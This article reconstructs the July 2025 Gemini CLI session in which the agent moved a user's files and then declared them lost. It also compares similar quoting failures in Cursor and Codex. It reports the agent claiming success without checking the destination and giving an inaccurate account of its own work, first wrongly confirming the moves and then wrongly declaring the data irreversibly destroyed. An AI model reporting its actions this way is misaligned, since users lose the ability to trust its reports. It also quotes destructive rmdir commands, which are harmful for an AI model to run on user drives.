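# The Gemini CLI File-Loss Report of July 2025

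## The request, the commands and the missing files

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets a language model run commands on a user's computer, had destroyed a folder of his files. He had asked it to do some tidying. It ran a command to create a new folder, then more commands to move everything into it. Afterwards Gupta could find neither the new folder nor the files, and the program, after some searching, printed a long apology for losing his data. He concluded that the new folder had never existed and that the files had overwritten one another, and the press repeated this. He seems to have later withdrawn the main claim. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News quoted him as writing on GitHub, which hosts the program's code, that a deeper search had found the files in the top folder of his C: drive. The site frontpage has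 a copy of that thread.

Every account of the case relies on three documents by Gupta: a blog post, GitHub bug report 4586, and the session record, a text log of the conversation and commands that he attached to the bug report. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, links to the last two and calls the log "purported". ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* described the GitHub post as deleted. People who had read these documents quoted the main commands in the Hacker News thread, so the commands are still public. The computer's output is much harder to establish, because commenters paraphrased only a little of it and reporters mostly passed on Gupta's interpretation.

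### Gemini CLI and Gupta's test

Gemini CLI is a command-line agent, a program that lets a language model repeatedly read files and run commands on the user's computer from a text terminal. The category was only months old. Simon Willison's *Gemini CLI* lists Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June. Willison, a programmer who had a few days of early access, thought Gemini CLI was very good and singled out its judgement about when to read a file and when to run a command. A few weeks later, Gupta found much the same judgement lacking.

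Google released the whole program as open source under the Apache 2 licence, so anyone could read the code that connected the model to the disk. In its launch announcement, *Gemini CLI*, Google asked users to post issues on the project's GitHub page, where Gupta filed his bug report. The program used the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, anyone with a personal Google account could use it free, up to 60 model requests a minute and 1,000 a day. This allowance made it easy for people who do not program for a living to use the tool. Google has since begun moving users to a successor, with a 2026 notice titled *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*.

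Gupta is a product lead at Cyware, a cybersecurity firm, according to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025). Mashable's reporter reached him through a matching account on X, and he confirmed that he had written the post. He added a note to the post saying he was not a developer, "just a curious PM experimenting with Vibe Coding". Vibe coding means describing the software you want in ordinary language and letting a model write and run it, without paying close attention to the code. Gupta told Mashable that he used Gemini 2.5 Pro for everyday tasks, so he was familiar with the model, even if not with the agent.

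Gupta had been building things with Claude Code and wanted to see how Google's tool compared. He started Gemini CLI in `claude-code-experiments`, a separate folder he had made for these trials. Mashable described the code in it as purely experimental. No account gives the number of files, their size or their names. A count would have made the later arguments about where the files went much easier to settle.

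### What happens when an agent runs a command

A language model produces text and cannot read or change files itself. Some of that text can be a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs. The agent is the ordinary software around the model. It carries out the tool call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces another tool call or a message to the user. This loop runs until the model produces a message with no tool call. Osmani's *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks* explains that, by default, Gemini CLI asks the user for approval before any call that changes the system.

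In this loop, the model's only information about the disk is the text in the conversation. If a command fails and the result does not make that clear, the model bases its next step on wrong information, which stays uncorrected until a later command returns text that contradicts it.

Willison found eleven tools in Gemini CLI at launch. They include `read-file`, `write-file`, `ls` for listing a folder's contents, a few for searching files and the web, and `shell` for running commands. None is specifically for moving files, so the agent had to use `shell` to reorganise a folder.

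A shell is a program that interprets typed commands. Windows has two in common use, the older `cmd.exe` and the newer PowerShell. Both accept `mkdir`, which makes a folder, and `move`, which moves files and folders, but the two shells behave differently, which can cause mistakes. When `mkdir` succeeds, `cmd.exe` prints nothing, while PowerShell prints a short listing of the new folder. The `move` command can also rename files. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it and keeps its name. If nothing exists at the destination, a single file takes the destination as its new name.

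When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code. Zero normally means success and any other number means failure. The exit code is separate from the command's printed output, so a command can print nothing and still return a failure code. An agent that passes both the output and the exit code to the model gives it two chances to detect an error.

The project directory is the folder in which the user started the agent, and the agent's file tools work only inside it. For Gupta that was `claude-code-experiments`. The parent folder is the one that contains the current folder, and in a path two dots stand for it. Gupta went to his desktop to look for the new folder, so the parent was evidently the desktop, and the arrangement that the agent's commands aimed at looked like this:

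```
Desktop\
    claude-code-experiments\    (the project directory)
    anuraag_xyz project\        (the intended new folder)
```

The path `..` is relative and refers to the folder one level above the one the shell is working in when the command runs. If the shell was in the project directory, `..` led to the desktop, but if it was in another folder, `..` led to that folder's parent.

The last concept is the wildcard, `*`, which stands for every matching file name. In `cmd.exe`, `move * somewhere` moves every file in the current folder to `somewhere` but leaves subfolders behind, a distinction that mattered in Gupta's session.

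### The request

In a single sentence, Gupta told the agent to "rename the folder you are in to call it 'AI CLI experiments'" and to "move all the existing files within this folder to 'anuraag_xyz project'". A commenter quoted the instruction, and frontpage reproduces it.

A person would probably understand this at once, but it doesn't specify where `anuraag_xyz project` should be. Gupta most likely wanted the renamed folder to hold trials of several agents, with the existing Claude work in its own subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) likewise described the destination as a new sub-directory. The agent's commands instead put the destination in the parent folder, next to the project directory. Gupta does not seem to have objected, and he later looked for the folder on the desktop, so the agent may have told him where it would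 be, or he may have meant that all along.

A subfolder would have stayed inside the project directory, where the agent's `ls` tool could have listed it and Gupta would have seen it when he opened the directory. With a folder one level up, the agent's commands would work as intended only if `..` pointed where the agent assumed.

### The refusal to rename

The agent first tried to rename the folder and failed. Its next message began "I see. It seems I can't rename the directory I'm currently in", and then announced a different approach. The agent was right about this, as WinBuzzer notes. Windows blocks renaming a folder that a running program is using as its working folder, and the agent was running in that folder.

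The wording suggests that the agent was reacting to an error the shell had just returned, so it had probably tried the command. Neither the command nor the error text appears in the press reports or the thread. If the shell did return an error, the loop was working as intended at this point, because the model received the error as text and took account of it in its next message.

WinBuzzer reports that the agent's workaround was to create the new folder first and then move the files into it. This left out half of the request, renaming the original folder to `AI CLI experiments`, and the public accounts don't show the agent returning to it. Moving everything out of `claude-code-experiments` would have left Gupta with an empty folder under its old name, which he could have renamed by hand after closing the agent.

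One commenter, who had seen similar behaviour in Claude, said the phrase "Let's try a different approach" made him nervous. In his experience, it tends to appear when something has made the task impossible as asked, which is when the agent should stop and consult the user. Here the obstacle was small and the workaround sensible enough, but the agent could have asked Gupta to close the session and rename the folder himself, which would have taken a few seconds.

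### Making the new folder

The agent then ran

```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The agent correctly put the folder name in quotation marks because it contains a space. Without them, the shell would treat it as two names and make two folders.

The shell's output is the most contested point in the case, and it is not public. Gupta wrote that the command had failed without the agent recognising it, and called this the point "where the hallucination began". WinBuzzer and the AI Incident Database adopted that reading. Ukv, a commenter on Hacker News, argued that `mkdir` does not fail silently and described the command as having produced no error. If that is right, the command may have succeeded, since `mkdir` prints nothing in `cmd.exe` when it succeeds. Or it may have failed, and the agent program may have lost the error message or exit code before it reached the model. Gupta's conclusion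 depends on the second possibility, which nothing in the public record directly shows. Gupta inferred from the missing folder that `mkdir` had failed.

It is undisputed that the agent took the result to mean the folder existed. It went straight on to use the folder without running a command to check.

### Moving the files

The next command was

```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

In `cmd.exe`, a command that moves several files normally prints each one, followed by a count of files moved. No press report or commenter quotes that count, though it would be useful evidence of what happened. Whatever the output was, the agent proceeded as if the move had succeeded, at least in part.

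The agent then listed the project directory. Some of the output survives at second hand in the thread, where two commenters who went through the log agree that the files had gone and only the subfolders remained. This is probably the most solid fact about the session. The `move` command did something, because an outright refusal would have left the files in place.

The folders left behind in the listing also suggest that `cmd.exe` ran Gemini CLI's commands, since `move *` in PowerShell would have moved the folders along with the files. The AI Incident Database describes the session record as a "full powershell conversation". Most likely, Gupta typed his commands in a PowerShell window, and Gemini CLI, running inside it, passed its own commands to `cmd.exe`. The shell matters because it determines what `move` does when its destination is missing.

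A commenter named clippyplz noticed that the agent seemed surprised by the leftover folders, as if it had expected `*` to include them. If so, this was a small, ordinary mistake about Windows, and the agent recovered from it the right way, by comparing the result with the plan and acting on the difference. But it checked only the folder the files had left, not the one where they should have arrived.

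### Moving the subfolders

The agent then moved the remaining subfolders one at a time. The public accounts do not include the exact commands, their output or the number of folders. Each command presumably named a folder and gave the same destination as before.

These commands emptied the project directory, according to the agent's closing message. This is one of the few claims in that message that the agent was well placed to make, because its file tools could list only that directory. The emptied directory also means that the shell accepted the folder moves, or enough of them to clear the directory.

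The agent had by now run one `mkdir`, one wildcard move and several single moves, and had treated them all as successful. The message telling Gupta that the job was done is not public, but he next went to look at the result, which fits a report of success. In its later apology, the agent admitted that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful.

### The search and the attempt to undo

Gupta checked his desktop for `anuraag_xyz project` but could not find it, Mashable reports. According to WinBuzzer, he then asked the agent to put things back as they had been.

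To move the files back, the agent had to find them, so it ran a series of searches. The searches are not public in full, but commenters who read the log described three things about them.

- The agent kept repeating that "I can only see and interact with files and folders inside the project directory". This was true of its file tools. It sat oddly with the fact that its shell commands had just been addressing the parent folder, as clippyplz pointed out.
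- Another commenter thought that the agent had lost track of its own plan and begun to look for the new folder inside the current one, where its commands had never tried to put it.
- At some point a command did list the desktop. Clippyplz reported that the output showed neither a folder nor a file with the new name.

The third observation agrees with what Gupta saw but is hard to reconcile with his explanation. If each file had taken the name `anuraag_xyz project` and overwritten the one before it, the last file should have been on the desktop under that name. Slashdot's summary of the post repeated the claim that only the last file survived, but nobody in the public accounts produced that file.

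After several failed searches, the agent stopped looking and printed its confession, in which it declared the data lost and the failure irreversible. It had found an empty project directory and a desktop without the expected folder, and its move commands had not visibly failed. This evidence showed that the files were not where they should have been, but not that they no longer existed. According to Gupta's later comment, as quoted in the thread, they were two or more levels further up, in the drive root, which none of the searches described in the thread covered.

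### Dates and version

The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 21 July 2025 without explaining why, so this could be the day of the session or the day Gupta filed his report. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the case on 24 July, along with an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* reproduces the opening of that article. Mashable's report followed on 25 July. WinBuzzer also dates Gupta's write-up to 25 July, which cannot be right for the first version if Ars Technica was already drawing on it a day earlier. Most likely WinBuzzer used the date of its own article or of a revised post. The session therefore took place no later than 24 July, and on or shortly before 21 July if the database is right, when Gemini CLI had been public for only weeks.

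The published accounts do not give the version of Gemini CLI that Gupta used. This omission matters because the program is open source, so a version number would let anyone look up the exact code that ran his commands. That code determined which shell received the commands, which folder the shell started in, and how much of the output and exit code went back to the model. The explanations of the missing files depend on these details.

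Testing a later version is a poor substitute because the program changed so fast. In its 2026 notice, Google counted 6,000 merged pull requests (changes accepted into the project's code) since the launch the year before, an average of more than ten a day.

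## Where the files went

### The overwriting account

According to Gupta's blog post, `mkdir` failed to create the folder `anuraag_xyz project`, so `move` treated that name as a new file name. Gupta thought the wildcard had made `move` do this separately for each file, so that each one took the same name and replaced the one before it until only the last file remained. Ars Technica repeated this account, and the AI Incident Database entry still describes the moves as overwriting every file but one.

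The account starts from the fact that `move` renames a single file when nothing exists at the destination. On Hacker News, the commenter crazygringo called this atrocious design by today's standards, although the Linux command `mv` works the same way. Another commenter, int_19h, pointed out that Windows has had a separate renaming command, `ren`, since the first version of DOS, so `move` never needed to rename anything.

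The account begins with `mkdir` failing, which is improbable. The command usually fails because a file or folder already has the name, the name contains a forbidden character, or the user lacks permission. None of these is likely for a new name on a user's own desktop.

Gupta wrote that `move` had renamed the files "within the original directory", but the destination began with `..`, which points one level up. Crazygringo took the phrase for a typing error and read it as the parent folder. Both readings are wrong, because the session's listings of the original directory and its parent, the desktop, showed no file called `anuraag_xyz project`.

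Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation of the `move` command. Two commenters, magicalist and gerdesj, opened the page he linked and reported that it does not describe this behaviour.

### What `move` does when the folder is missing

The most damaging objection came from two commenters, layer8 and Ukv, who said `move` cannot do what Gupta described. They wrote that when a wildcard matches several files and the destination does not exist, the command stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", without moving or overwriting anything.

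A third commenter, llm_nerd, disagreed with Gupta and the other two commenters. He claimed that a wildcard move creates the missing folder and puts the files into it. He said anyone could easily verify this, but he posted no output.

No one in the thread posted a test of a wildcard move of several files on Windows. Fireattack posted output from a Windows prompt, but only for a single file. Moving a file to a missing folder written with a trailing backslash, `..\1\`, failed with "The system cannot find the path specified". Moving a file onto an existing one brought up the prompt "Overwrite D:\3\test\1?". Another commenter, do_not_redeem, tried several files on Linux, where `mv` failed with "No such file or directory".

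The documentation of two related commands points the same way as layer8 and Ukv:

- PowerShell has its own command for moving files, and Microsoft's *Move-Item* covers the case of several text files sent to a missing folder. The first file takes the folder's name and the command then reports an error because a file of that name already exists. An older copy of the page from Microsoft adds that the missing directory "is not created for you". At most one file would change its name, and none would disappear.
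- JP Software, which sells a replacement for `cmd.exe`, advises users to hand its `MOVE` command all the files as one list, because the command can then detect the error and halt. If it receives the file names one at a time, it has no way of knowing that more are coming.

The overwriting account probably went wrong by missing the distinction JP Software makes. `move *` is one command with a list of files, but Gupta's explanation treats it as a series of independent commands.

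Layer8 and Ukv are most likely right about the error message. They quoted the same wording, and neither the Linux command nor the PowerShell one creates a folder for a group of files. The wildcard move did take Gupta's files out of the project directory, so the destination must have already been a folder if layer8 and Ukv are right, or become one during the move if llm_nerd is right. In both cases, a folder somewhere held the files intact. The only exception would be a project directory with a single loose file, which `move` might have renamed, but then no other file could have overwritten it.

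Even separate moves might not have destroyed anything without warning, because `move` normally asks before it replaces a file, as fireattack's output shows. Layer8 noted that it does not ask when run from a batch file (a saved list of commands), and thought the agent might have worked that way. Nobody in the thread established whether commands from Gemini CLI count as coming from a batch file, so the lack of a prompt is weaker evidence against overwriting than the missing file.

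### Three files in four cases

Suppose the project directory contains `a.txt`, `b.txt`, `c.txt` and a subfolder called `old`, and the agent tries to move everything to `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The table shows what happens to the three files, assuming layer8 and Ukv are right about the error message.

| Situation | What happens to the three files | Files left in the project directory | New item on the desktop |
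|---|---|---|---|
| The folder exists on the desktop; one `move *` | All three go into it | None | A folder |
| The folder is missing; one `move *` | The command stops with an error | All three | None |
| The folder is missing; three single moves | Only `c.txt` survives, under the name `anuraag_xyz project` | None | One file |
| The path leads to the drive root, and `mkdir` made the folder there; one `move *` | All three go into `C:\anuraag_xyz project` | None | None |
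| **What people observed** | **Gupta later reported finding them in the root of `C:`** | **None** | **None** |

The drive root is the only location that matches the observations. Gupta would have seen the folder if it had been on the desktop, and if the folder had not existed, the wildcard move would have left the files where they were. Three separate moves of one file each come closest to the overwriting account, but they would have left a file on the desktop, and the agent ran a single wildcard move.

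The subfolders are further evidence. According to JP Software's manual, moving a folder to a target that does not exist creates the target and puts the folder's contents there, for compatibility with `cmd.exe`. So if `mkdir` and the wildcard move had both failed, the agent's next command, `move old "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, would in effect have renamed `old`, leaving a folder on the desktop with exactly the name Gupta was looking for. If a renamed file had already taken that name, the folder move would have failed, because Windows does not let a folder replace a file, and `old` would have stayed in the project directory.

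The project directory ended up empty, and the desktop had neither a file nor a folder with the new name. If `..` had led to the desktop, the moves would have left a visible trace there whether or not `mkdir` had worked, so `..` must have led somewhere else. This is the misplaced-files account, in which the files moved intact to a place where neither the agent nor the user looked. The argument relies on the desktop listing that clippyplz read in the log and on Gupta's own look at his desktop, which agree. A close reader of the log could have reached this conclusion without knowing where the files were. A commenter called daxfohl nearly did, first suspecting that the tool had deleted the files, then writing that they had to be somewhere other than the desktop and suggesting the root folder.

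### Gupta's retraction

Gupta seems to have confirmed the misplaced-files account. In the same thread on frontpage, a comment by suttontom links to and quotes his reply under GitHub issue 4586: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." Gupta apologised for raising the alarm and thanked a user called amensel for flagging the matter. He said that the agent's replies, and later analysis by AI models, had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". He still considered the bug valid "from a user experience perspective", though not nearly as severe.

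Suttontom gave no date for the reply, but the copy of the thread dates from February 2026 and shows his comment as six months old. Gupta must therefore have withdrawn the claim within a few weeks of making it.

One commenter's quotation is weak evidence, especially since that commenter, Suttontom, went on to call Gupta technically incompetent. It is still credible, partly because Suttontom linked to the specific comment, so other readers could check the quotation. The quoted words also embarrass their author, who had little reason to write them if they were untrue, and they give the only location in the table that fits the session.

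Gupta wrote "these files", so it is unclear whether he recovered everything. He also wrote "in the C:\ root", which could mean the files were loose in the drive's top folder or inside another folder there. The second is more likely because, by default, Windows lets an ordinary account create folders in `C:\` but not loose files, and a wildcard move of several files needs a destination folder.

Suttontom concluded that the deletion "never actually happened". If the quotation is genuine, no data was deleted, but the agent did put a user's files in a place he had not chosen and then told him they were gone for good.

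### How `..` could lead to the drive root

On a standard Windows installation, Gupta's project directory would have been at `C:\Users\<name>\Desktop\claude-code-experiments`. The desktop is one step up and `C:\` is three steps further, so a path that begins with a single `..` should not lead to `C:\`.

Ukv suggested that the agent's shell had been working in a different folder, perhaps a link to the project directory stored among Gemini's program files, so that `..` led to the folder containing the link. A shell in the wrong folder would not explain the session, because `*` and `..` both start from the folder the shell is working in. `move *` took the right files, so the shell was in the project directory or in a link to it. For the files to end up in `C:\`, such a link would have had to sit directly in the drive root. The *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* page of Gemini CLI's documentation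 does not mention links. According to the page, a command runs in the project's top folder unless the model names another folder inside the project.

Gwynforthewyn wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the parent folder was outside the area the agent was allowed to touch. But if `mkdir` had been blocked, the folder would have been missing when the agent ran its next commands, and none of the missing-folder cases in the table matches what people saw.

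A better candidate explanation is that the agent wrote a correct command, which gained a backslash before each quotation mark on its way to the shell. No source confirms this conjecture for Gemini CLI, but each step is easy to follow.

According to the documentation page, Gemini CLI ran Windows commands with `cmd.exe /c`, which opens the older Windows shell, runs one command and closes it. The page is undated, but it is consistent with the session, in which `move *` left the subfolders behind, as it does in `cmd.exe`. Google later switched to PowerShell, according to a newer edition of the page, Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*. Anyone who repeats Gupta's request with a current version is therefore testing a different shell.

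Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript outside a web browser. To start another program on Windows, Node.js has to combine everything it passes on into one line of text, with quotation marks around any part that contains spaces. If that part already contains quotation marks, Node.js puts a backslash before each one to mark it as ordinary text. Most Windows programs follow this convention and remove the backslashes, but `cmd.exe` does not. In *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect" on CMD/Terminal*, Copilot (2026) attributed a bug in an unrelated program to this difference, because `cmd.exe` treats the quotation mark in `\"` as the end of the quoted text. Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant, so this explanation, like the ones that misled Gupta, came from a model. But the project's maintainer accepted the fix, and the account of Node.js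 is accurate.

Applied to the agent's first command, the convention would work out like this:

```
The agent's command:       mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
What Node.js would send:   cmd.exe /c "mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\""
What cmd.exe would run:    mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"
The path, without quotes:  \..\anuraag_xyz project\
The folder it creates:     C:\anuraag_xyz project
```

`cmd.exe` removes the outermost pair of quotation marks and runs what is left, treating the added backslashes as part of the path. On Windows, a path that starts with a backslash begins at the root of the current drive, here `C:\`. The `..` that follows has no effect because nothing is above the root. The path is therefore valid but points to an unintended folder, which `mkdir` creates without reporting an error.

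Most other quoted paths would have failed with an error. A full path such as `"C:\Users\..."` would have become `\C:\Users\...`, which is not a legal path, and `cmd.exe` would have rejected it. Copilot's bug was of this kind. The program tried to open a folder by its full path, and an error message appeared. A path that began with `..` could go wrong without any message.

The conjecture holds only if Gemini CLI started `cmd.exe` directly, as if it were any other program, and left one Node.js setting alone. That setting turns off the added backslashes, and Node.js switches it on automatically when a program asks it to run a command through the Windows shell. The documentation slightly supports a direct start, because it names `cmd.exe /c`, while Node.js uses the options `/d /s /c` when it starts the shell itself. The program's source code from July 2025 would show whether it met both conditions.

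### The same quoting in other agents

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported a much more destructive failure with the same characters in the command. In *[Windows] Agent Shell* (2026), a user called Aleksey_Nm described how Cursor's agent tried to delete one temporary folder on his `D:` drive on 28 July 2026:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
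```

`rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Windows logged about 210,000 file deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The error messages listed folders such as `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`, which are directly under the drive root. Aleksey_Nm blamed the backslash before the closing quotation mark. A reply on behalf of Cursor agreed that this quoting can make the deletion "resolve to the drive root" and called it a known pattern.

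Cuckoo_guo had reported a similar case on the forum earlier in 2026, in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*. A Cursor representative explained that a path can collapse to the drive root when quotation marks pass between PowerShell and `cmd.exe`.

The backslash before the opening quotation mark is a simpler explanation than the backslash before the closing one. PowerShell does not use a backslash to escape quotation marks. If PowerShell read the command first, it would have ended the string at `\"` and passed `rmdir` a lone backslash as its first path, which means the root of the current drive. The error messages begin with a backslash and no drive letter, as one would expect if the deletion started there.

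The Cursor cases confirm that a stray backslash from mishandled quotation marks can send a Windows command to the drive root, and that this has happened to users of coding agents. They do not confirm that it happened to Gupta. Cursor's commands probably went through PowerShell first, whereas Gemini CLI's went from Node.js to `cmd.exe`. Cursor's `rmdir` would also have received the root itself, while the conjecture is that Gemini CLI's `mkdir` received a path that passed through the root.

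A report on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, is a weaker parallel. A user described how OpenAI's agent Codex ran `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""` to remove a small test folder but emptied the whole workspace. He suspected that the quoted name was lost as the command passed through two shells, so `rmdir` acted on the current folder. He reported damage only to the workspace.

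### Testing the conjecture against the session

If Node.js added the backslashes, it added them to every quoted path in the session, so the conjecture can be tested by checking whether it fits all of the agent's commands.

- **The failed rename.** Neither the press reports nor the thread quotes the exact command. If it contained a quoted path such as `"..\claude-code-experiments"`, the shell would have looked for that folder in `C:\` and not found it. The rename would also have failed without any quoting problem, since the agent was running in that folder. The error text would distinguish the two. A message that the folder was in use would point to the ordinary cause, and one that the shell could not find it would point to the quotation marks.
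- **`mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.** The folder appears in `C:\`, and `cmd.exe` prints nothing because the command succeeded. This agrees with Ukv's description of a command that produced no error, and it removes the need for a silent failure.
- **`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.** The `*` has no quotation marks around it, so it still refers to the project directory. The destination changes in the same way as in `mkdir` and leads to the new folder in `C:\`. All the files arrive there and the subfolders stay behind, as the log records. The output would have looked normal too, since `move` prints the original location of each file and not its destination.
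- **The moves of the subfolders.** These fit only if the agent wrote the folder names without quotation marks. `move old "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would have worked. In `move "old" "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, the source would have become `\old\`, a folder in the drive root that did not exist, and the command would have failed. The project directory ended up empty, so the conjecture requires unquoted names.
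- **The listing of the desktop.** A plain `dir ..` has no quotation marks and would have listed the real desktop, where there was nothing to find.

The agent's searches pose the biggest problem for the conjecture. If the agent ever ran `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, the added backslashes would have sent that command to `C:\` too, and it would have listed the missing files. No commenter mentions such a result, so either the agent never ran this obvious command or the conjecture is wrong. The agent kept saying that it could see only the project directory, so it may have stopped using the shell and relied on its file tools, which could not look outside that directory.

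The session record Gupta attached to his bug report should contain the answer, because it includes the subfolder moves and the searches in full. A direct test would be just as good. Someone could install a July 2025 release of Gemini CLI on Windows, start it in an empty folder on the desktop, have it run `mkdir "..\test folder"`, and look in `C:\`.

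## Why the agent did not notice

The model's only information about the disk was the text its tools returned, so the agent's mistake must have come from that text or from how the model interpreted it. Because Google published the shell tool's documentation and code, one can work out fairly closely what the text contained.

### What the shell tool returned

The Gemini CLI documentation page on the shell tool, in a copy stored on 3 July 2025, lists what the tool returned after each command, including the command itself, the directory in which it ran, its output and its exit code. The output came in two parts because programs write ordinary results to one stream, stdout, and error messages to another, stderr. The page advises checking stderr, a separate error field and the exit code to find out whether a command succeeded.

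An early version of the tool's source code, undated but with the same fields, shows how the program filled them in. If `mkdir` succeeded, the result that the model received would have begun like this:

```
Command: mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
Directory: (root)
Stdout: (empty)
Stderr: (empty)
Error: (none)
Exit Code: 0
```

Every line of the tool's output would have been true even if the new folder had been in `C:\`. The first line repeated the command as the model had written it, so it would not have shown any change made before the command reached `cmd.exe`. The second line was a fixed label that the tool printed whenever the model had not named a folder. It referred to the project directory, not the drive root. The current Gemini CLI documentation describes this field as the execution path, but even a full path there would not have helped, because the shell was in the right folder and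 only the destination was wrong. Stdout was empty, as it is after any successful `mkdir` in `cmd.exe`, and the exit code was zero because the shell had created a folder. No line gave that folder's full path, which would have exposed the problem.

The same code supports the conjecture that stray backslashes sent the folder to the drive root. The early version starts `cmd.exe` directly and does not change the Node.js setting for backslashes, both of which the conjecture requires. This makes the conjecture a good deal more likely, though testing the right release on Windows would be better evidence than reading the code. If the conjecture is correct, the space in `anuraag_xyz project` started the chain of errors, because it led the model to add the quotation marks.

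### What a failed command would have looked like

Gupta's explanation is correct only if `mkdir` failed and the model missed the failure, even though the tool gave the model both the error message and the exit code.

The early version stopped collecting output as soon as a command ended, but the last text from a very fast command can arrive slightly later. An error message from `mkdir` could therefore have been lost, so an empty stderr field did not prove that the command had printed no error. The exit code did not depend on the captured output, so the model would still have received `Exit Code: 1`.

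When a command printed nothing, the user also saw a line with the exit code if it was not zero, or a blank screen if the command succeeded. Ukv's description suggests that the screen was blank after `mkdir`. If it was, and if the version Gupta used worked the same way, the command succeeded.

Gupta's blog post apparently blamed the number of different error codes that `mkdir` can return. In the thread on frontpage, Gwynforthewyn replied that programs don't normally distinguish between these codes and only check whether the result is zero. This is right, and it also applies to a language model, which doesn't need to interpret a particular code to detect that it isn't zero.

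### Two different faults

Reports of the case ran together two faults that look alike from outside:

- The model misreads a failed command. The result contains an error or a non-zero exit code, and the model carries on as if the command had worked.
- The model takes a successful command to have had the intended effect. The result reports success and is correct, but the effect was something other than what the model wanted.

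Almost everyone who described the case chose the first explanation, that the command failed and the agent believed it had succeeded. *Remediation*, a blog post Vanlightly wrote after reading the transcript, gives the same account. In its apology, the agent explained both `mkdir`, which it supposed had "likely failed silently", and the moves this way.

The misplaced-files account fits the second fault. On that account, `mkdir` made a folder and the moves put the files in it, so the model correctly treated its commands as successful but had the wrong location for the folder. In its apology, it then retracted the correct claim that the moves had succeeded, while still assuming that the files could only have gone to a folder on the desktop.

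The advice on the documentation page is enough to catch the first fault, because the model only has to read the exit code. In the second, the exit code, stderr and the error field all correctly show no error, so the model can catch the fault only by running another command that checks the disk.

Vanlightly called the problem "mental model drift", meaning that the agent's internal account of the files no longer matched the disk, and he asked how an agent could ever detect this. The question is hard in general, but in Gupta's session one short command would have revealed the mismatch.

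### Three places for a verification read

The Ukrainian site dev.ua quotes Gupta, in translation, as saying that the main mistake was the lack of a "read after write" stage. In his view, an agent should run a read such as `ls` or `dir` immediately after issuing a command to change the file system. This diagnosis holds even though he was wrong about where the files went. It fits the misplaced-files account better than his own, because under his account the model could have caught the failure from the exit code alone.

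The table gives a verification read for each of three points in the session. A verification read is a command that only looks at the result of an earlier command. The last column assumes that the files went to a folder in `C:\`.

| Point in the session | Command | If the folder had been on the desktop | What Gupta's agent would have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| After `mkdir` | `dir /b ..` | The desktop's contents, including `anuraag_xyz project` | The desktop's contents without that name |
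| After the first `move` | `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The moved files, under a heading with the desktop's path | "File Not Found", or the files under the heading `C:\anuraag_xyz project` |
| Before reporting success | `dir /s /b "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | Every file and subfolder, each with its full path on the desktop | "File Not Found", or full paths beginning `C:\anuraag_xyz project` |

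The first read was the most valuable because no file had moved yet, so the agent could have stopped with only one misplaced empty folder on the disk. But it would have had to check the names in the listing rather than the exit code. `dir /b ..` returns zero whenever it can list the desktop, whether or not the new folder is there.

After the first `move`, the agent listed only the source folder. According to Vanlightly, it declared the stage complete when that listing showed no files. But the listing would have shown no files whether they had reached the destination, landed somewhere else or no longer existed. Listing the destination would have revealed the problem while the subfolders were still in their old place.

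A careful person would make the last read before telling someone that a job is done. It is of little use without something to compare it with, so the agent should also have listed the project directory before it started, then checked that every file on the first list appeared on the second. With `/s /b`, the command prints the full path of each item, so every line would have shown the wrong location.

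Two rows of the table have two possible answers in the last column because the stray backslashes, if they were the cause, would also have sent a quoted path in `dir` to `C:\`. The heading of the listing would then have shown where the files were. A check that returns only yes or no would have been misleading, because `if exist "..\anuraag_xyz project" echo yes` would have looked in `C:\`, found the folder there and printed "yes". A check is more reliable when it can't fail in the same way as the step it verifies, so the unquoted `dir ..` is the safest of the three.

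Llm_nerd correctly pointed out that testing whether a folder exists before creating it is redundant, because `mkdir` reports an error if the name is taken. This objection does not apply to a check made afterwards. Some coding agents are instructed to verify the directory before running a command that creates files or folders. That check would have passed here, because the desktop existed and was the right place.

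### Could the agent have looked?

In its apology, the agent claimed that the "security constraints" of its environment kept it from searching outside the project directory. If this were true, the missing reads would be Google's fault and not the model's.

The restriction was real for the file tools, and it was still in place after the summer of 2025. According to a bug report, `list_directory` and `glob` (a tool that finds files by name pattern) ignored a setting meant to give them access to more directories, although a command-line option for the same purpose worked. The report was posted under the name Manamama-Gemini-Cloud-AI-01 and is presented as the work of an AI running through Gemini CLI, written without a request from its user. It therefore deserves some caution, but it describes the same restriction that Gupta's agent kept repeating.

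In practice, the shell tool could list folders outside the project, since a shell that can write there can usually list them too. The command that listed the desktop during the search would also have worked right after `mkdir`.

The model could also have checked for the folder without sending a quoted path to `cmd.exe`. The shell tool let the model name a folder for a command to run in, and the early version of the code checked that folder before starting the shell. It refused absolute paths and folders that did not exist, but allowed paths that began with `..`. If the model had asked to run a plain `dir` in `..\anuraag_xyz project`, the program would have looked for the folder on the desktop and rejected the command with the reason "Directory must exist." I would not expect a model to think of this as a test, but it could easily have come across the error by running its next command in the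 new folder.
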